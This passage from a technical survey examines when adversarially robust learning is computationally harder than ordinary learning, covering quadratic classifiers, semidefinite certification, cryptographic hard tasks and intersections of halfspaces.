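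Calibration is at best a rough guide to robust error on real data. Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digit 0 from each of the other nine digits in the MNIST data set, with γ = 0.1 and 50 trials per pair. Averaged over the nine pairs, the robust error was 10.3 percent for the ramp loss, 11.4 percent for the hinge loss, 13.0 percent for the sigmoid loss and 28.6 percent for the logistic loss. Of these four, only the ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated, yet the hinge loss had a lower robust error than the sigmoid loss on seven of the nine pairs.

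## Where robust learning becomes harder than ordinary learning

Halfspaces can still be learned efficiently under the robustness requirement when the labels are clean and the perturbation sets have an efficient separation oracle. But according to Montasser and colleagues, there is strong evidence that some efficiently learnable classes cannot be robustly learned efficiently.

The result for halfspaces requires clean labels, an efficient way to find the adversary's best move, and a robust classifier in a class that the learner can search efficiently. Label noise can make learning intractable even at radius zero, so it does not separate robust from ordinary learning. A gap between the two can appear when either of the other conditions fails.

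### Quadratic threshold functions

A degree-2 threshold function, or quadratic classifier, labels x as sign(p(x)), where the polynomial p may contain squares and products of two coordinates. It is a halfspace once those squares and products are added as features, so a linear program can learn it from clean labels without an adversary. For 100 coordinates, the program solves for 5,151 coefficients.

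*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) shows that quadratic classifiers are harder to learn robustly against an ℓ∞ adversary than to learn ordinarily. The adversary can choose the best change to each coordinate separately when attacking a halfspace, but with a quadratic classifier the best change to one coordinate depends on the changes to the others.

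Suppose an input at the origin has label +1, and the classifier gives a perturbed point z the score

1.2 + z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃.

Changing a single coordinate does not change the score, because the other two are zero. The score is linear in each coordinate when the others stay fixed, so its lowest value over the box of radius r is at a corner, where every coordinate is r or −r. If all three signs agree, the products raise the score by 3r². Otherwise one sign differs from the other two, and the products lower it by r². The lowest score is therefore 1.2 − r², and the classifier withstands perturbations of any radius below √1.2, or about 1.10.

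The number of corners grows from eight with three coordinates to about 10^30 with 100. If the polynomial contains the product zᵢzⱼ for every linked pair in a graph, the adversary wants opposite signs on as many linked pairs as possible. This is the maximum cut problem again, so it is NP-hard even to check whether a quadratic classifier is robust at one input.

### An algorithm that gives up some radius

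The quadratics that are robust on the training data still form a convex set, by the same averaging argument as for halfspaces. The learner also needs only a certifier, and Awasthi and colleagues give an approximate one based on semidefinite programming, which generalizes linear programming.

The method replaces each number zᵢ with a vector of length at most r, and each product zᵢzⱼ with an inner product. The resulting problem can be solved efficiently. In the example, the adversary's best choice is three vectors of length r at 120 degrees to each other, so each inner product is −r²/2. The relaxed score is then 1.2 − 1.5r², which is positive for r below about 0.89. Because the vectors give the adversary more freedom than it has in the original problem, a positive relaxed score proves robustness. For r between about 0.89 and 1.10, the classifier is robust, but this method cannot prove it.

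When the relaxed score is negative, the algorithm looks for an actual perturbation. It draws a random Gaussian vector and sets each zᵢ to the inner product of that vector with the i-th solution vector. On average, the products zᵢzⱼ then equal the inner products in the relaxed solution, so a constant fraction of draws gives a score at least as low as the relaxed one. (Linear terms in the polynomial need one more vector, with a fixed length of 1.) But each zᵢ is a normal variable with standard deviation up to r, and the largest of n such variables is typically about r√(2·ln n), or 3.7r for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

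The certifier therefore either proves that no adversarial example exists within radius r or finds one within a radius of order r√(log n). A learner can use that example to make a cutting plane only if the perturbation lies within γ, because the quadratic the learner is looking for may misclassify examples perturbed by more than that. So the learner must run the certifier at a radius smaller than γ by a factor of order √(log n). If some quadratic is perfectly robust at γ, the learner finds one with low robust error at the smaller radius.

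### From hard certification to hard learning

Learning is not necessarily hard just because certification is, since a learner might pick a quadratic that is easy to check. Awasthi and colleagues rule this out by choosing training points that force any correct quadratic to resemble a given one.

The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a quadratic form xᵀAx with no squared terms has a maximum M below a number s when every coordinate of x is ±1. It adds a coordinate t and uses the classifier with score xᵀAx − t. One training point has x = 0 and t = 2γ, with label −1. The adversary can change each coordinate by up to γ, and does best by lowering t to γ and moving x to the best point with coordinates ±γ, which raises the score to γ²M − γ. With γ = 1/s, the classifier is robust at this point exactly when M < s.

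A constant classifier would also be robust there, so Awasthi and colleagues add more labelled points for every pair of coordinates. At one of these points, the pair contributes about 1 to xᵀAx, t is 2 and the label is −1, so the pair's contribution to the learned polynomial must stay below about 2. At another, x is doubled, which quadruples both contributions. Here t is 1 and the label is +1, so the learned contribution must exceed about 1, which means it was at least ¼ at the first point. The full set has on the order of n² points. They use these constraints to show that no quadratic is robust on the whole set if M is far above s.

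Therefore, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time proper learner reaches robust error below 25 percent at the full radius, even when some quadratic has robust error zero. Some loss of radius is also unavoidable. A quadratic form grows with the square of the radius, so a factor of η in its maximum corresponds to a factor of √η in the radius. The best known algorithms approximate M within a factor of order log n, which matches the √(log n) above. If NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, approximating M within a factor of (log n)^c is hard for some constant c > 0. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 takes much more than quasi-polynomial time, so it does not contradict this assumption.

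This result has limited implications for adversarial examples in practice, for two reasons. First, the factor √(2·ln n) is small, only about 5.3 for a million features. Second, the proof concerns proper learners, and an improper learner can solve its hard instances. If some classifier is perfectly robust at radius γ, training points with opposite labels must be more than 2γ apart in ℓ∞. Giving every point the label of its nearest training example is then robust on all the training points, and for a distribution on about n² points, a polynomial-size sample covers nearly all the probability. This argument is inferred from the construction and does not help with distributions spread over exponentially many points.

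Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust at an input is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. The problem combines a search over parameters with a check that every allowed perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. For a halfspace, the margin identity reduces that check to a single inequality.

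Awasthi and colleagues also tested a semidefinite attack on a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3. They compared it with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps inside the allowed box. The semidefinite attack found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 test images on which projected gradient descent had failed. Testing with an approximate adversary can therefore overstate a network's robustness.

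### Tasks with a hidden robust classifier

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proposed that computational limits might explain adversarial examples in general. They listed four possible reasons why known learning algorithms produce vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much data.
3. Enough data is available, but finding a robust classifier takes too much computing time.
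4. Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

If a finite list of N candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner with unlimited time can find one using a number of examples proportional to log N. This suggests that a lack of data is not what makes robust learning hard. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) strengthens the argument by showing that, for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed is linear in that dimension, where earlier bounds were exponential.

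Bubeck and colleagues hid a low-dimensional subspace in Gaussian data to show that computing time can be the obstacle to robust learning. Along each hidden direction, the two classes cluster at different positions but have the same low-order moments as a normal variable. A classifier that uses the subspace can tell the classes apart even after a large perturbation. A number of examples proportional to the dimension contains enough information to find the subspace, but a statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs exponentially many queries to do so, even with exponentially precise answers.

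So far the task is hard even without an adversary. Bubeck and colleagues then add one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A halfspace that uses only this coordinate classifies every example correctly, and a learner can find it easily. An adversary with radius above ρ can erase the difference between the classes in this coordinate, which leaves the learner with the original hard problem.

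*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a construction that is easier to follow and holds for all polynomial-time learners. It uses a pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code. A pseudorandom function F turns a secret key and a string x into one bit, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some of the bits have changed.

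The learning task is as follows:

- An input of class 0 is the bit 0 followed by an encoding of x and F(x).
- An input of class 1 is the bit 1 followed by an encoding of x and the opposite of F(x).

Suppose x = 101 and F(x) = 1, and let the code repeat every bit five times. The class 0 input is then 0 11111 00000 11111 11111. An adversary who may change two bits cannot overturn the majority in any block of five, so the decoder still recovers 101 and 1. Someone who knows the key computes F(101) = 1, sees that it matches the decoded bit, and answers class 0. Better codes tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits.

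Without an adversary, the learner can read the class from the first bit. Once the adversary sets that bit to 0 in every input, the learner has to predict F on strings it has never seen, and no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing. A learner with unlimited time would have enough data. If the key has 128 bits, such a learner could search all of the about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and any key that fits 10,000 examples is almost certainly right on at least 99 percent of new inputs.

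The construction assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, exist. This assumption is the weakest that can support most of cryptography, though it is stronger than P ≠ NP.

These results do not conflict with the theorem about halfspaces, because the robust classifier here is not a halfspace. The halfspace that reads the first bit is not robust. Evaluating the adversary is no obstacle either, since the decoder undoes every allowed change. The difficulty lies entirely in searching a class of functions that is hard to learn even without perturbations. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness comes from the pseudorandom function "and not from the perturbations".

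*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier cryptographic task in which the learner must distinguish random strings from the output of a generator whose secret is the factorization of a large number. The robust classifier in principle tolerates very large perturbations, but Degwekar and colleagues point out that the efficient version tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, because it tries every possible set of changes. A 1,000-bit string has about 166 million sets of three bits and about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten.

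Degwekar and colleagues also describe a task without a planted label bit. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination separates the classes when the inputs are clean. If the adversary flips a small random set of the m bits, on the order of √m, the learner has to decode a noisy random code, which is intractable assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. A classifier with secret information about the code can still decode efficiently. Because the perturbation itself creates the difficulty, this task is a better model of the proposed explanation.

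Another variant replaces F with a function that no efficient algorithm can predict on typical inputs. Proving that such functions exist requires no cryptographic assumption. In this variant, a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does, so a learner could not find an efficient one even with unlimited training time.

### From hard tasks back to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse, that a task of this kind yields a one-way function. In such a task, an efficient robust classifier exists, but one efficient adversary defeats every classifier that an efficient learner could find. Applying this adversary to random inputs from each class produces two distributions. They are very different, because the robust classifier can tell them apart. But no efficient algorithm with access only to samples can do so, because it would serve as a learned classifier that withstands the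 adversary. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function, and therefore secret-key encryption. If the task has certain additional properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

They call this a win-win result because either a robust classifier can be learned efficiently or the task is useful for cryptography. They would find it "very surprising" if cryptography came from natural tasks such as image classification, and they offer the optimistic reading that efficient robust learners for such tasks exist but have not been found.

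The argument has an acknowledged gap, because it requires a single adversary that works against every learned classifier, while real attacks usually target a particular model. If each learned classifier has its own weaknesses, the task does not necessarily yield a one-way function. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) notes that adversarial examples for one model often fool others too. This narrows the gap but does not close it, since the theorem needs an attack that works against all efficient learners.

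Cryptographic hardness can also appear in classes with a simple geometric description, such as intersections of halfspaces, which label a point positive if it lies on the positive side of every halfspace. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* reports lower bounds, based on lattice problems, for learning such intersections even without an adversary. These bounds weaken the intuition that cryptographic hardness arises only in artificial-looking classes, but they use specially designed input distributions, so they do not show that learning from image data is hard.

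### Intersections of halfspaces and small networks

After single halfspaces, the natural next class is intersections of halfspaces. Given an intersection, it is easy to check whether an ℓ∞ adversary can change a point's label. The adversary can move a point out if the nearest hyperplane is within reach, and can move a point in if the box of allowed perturbations around it meets the intersection, which a linear program can check. Any computational barrier must therefore come from finding the right halfspaces.

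That search is already difficult in ordinary learning. A negative example lies outside at least one of the halfspaces, but the learner does not know which. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first algorithm that learns an intersection of two halfspaces in n dimensions in time 2^o(n) for arbitrary inputs. The algorithm picks a random direction and keeps only the points far along it. With probability about 2^(−√n), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, this direction is close enough to one halfspace's weight vector that the halfspace gives nearly all of the kept points the same label. If that label is positive, the other halfspace alone determines how those points are labeled in the intersection, and linear programming can find it. The running time is 2^Õ(√n).

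A margin makes ordinary learning easier. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* cites an algorithm for learning intersections of k halfspaces with margin ρ whose running time is polynomial in n and k^O(1/ρ). For two halfspaces and a fixed margin, this is polynomial in n. Properly learning an intersection of two halfspaces is NP-hard in general, even without an adversary. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025) shows that, within suitable thin bands of the input space, an intersection of two margin halfspaces acts like a degree-2 threshold function with a smaller margin. None of these results shows that robust learning of intersections is harder than ordinary learning.

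For small neural networks, recent work suggests that the training algorithm limits robustness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies data in k clusters, for which a robust two-layer ReLU network exists. Gradient descent converges to a different network, whose robust radius is smaller by a factor of order √k, or about ten for 100 clusters. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network with only two hidden units. Gradient descent approaches the most robust solution, but after t steps the remaining gap in the margin is of order 1/ln t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Neither result rules out a faster algorithm for the same data, so both fit Bubeck and colleagues' fourth explanation (the right algorithm hasn't been found yet) better than their third (robust learning is computationally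 intractable).

### Do computational limits cause adversarial examples?

The table sorts the cases by where the difficulty comes from.

| Problem | Ordinary learning | Robust learning | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, clean labels, efficient oracle | Polynomial | Polynomial | None |
| Halfspaces, arbitrary label noise | NP-hard for proper learners | NP-hard for proper learners; polynomial in d at a fixed radius with slack | Label noise |
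| Quadratics, clean labels, ℓ∞ | Polynomial | NP-hard for proper learners; polynomial if the radius shrinks by order √(log n) | Evaluating the adversary |
| Pseudorandom function task | Polynomial | Intractable if one-way functions exist | Hypothesis class |
| Intersection of two halfspaces, clean labels | 2^Õ(√n) is the best known time | No additional barrier known | Hypothesis class |

The constructed tasks prove that a classifier can be vulnerable solely because no efficient learner can find a robust one, but they do not show that this happens with images or speech. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and add that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like. The quadratic result concerns a natural class, but its hard data sets are as artificial as the cryptographic ones.

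Halfspaces are evidence against any claim that robustness is computationally demanding in itself. They are only weak evidence about neural networks, which have no counterpart to the margin identity that makes halfspaces easy to learn robustly. For now, the small-network results explain some adversarial examples more directly, because they show both what the robust network is and why gradient descent does not find it.

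Computational limits can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning problem with a classifier for which adversarial examples exist but efficient attackers rarely find them. That classifier would be considered vulnerable under the definition of robust error used for halfspaces, which counts every adversarial example that exists.
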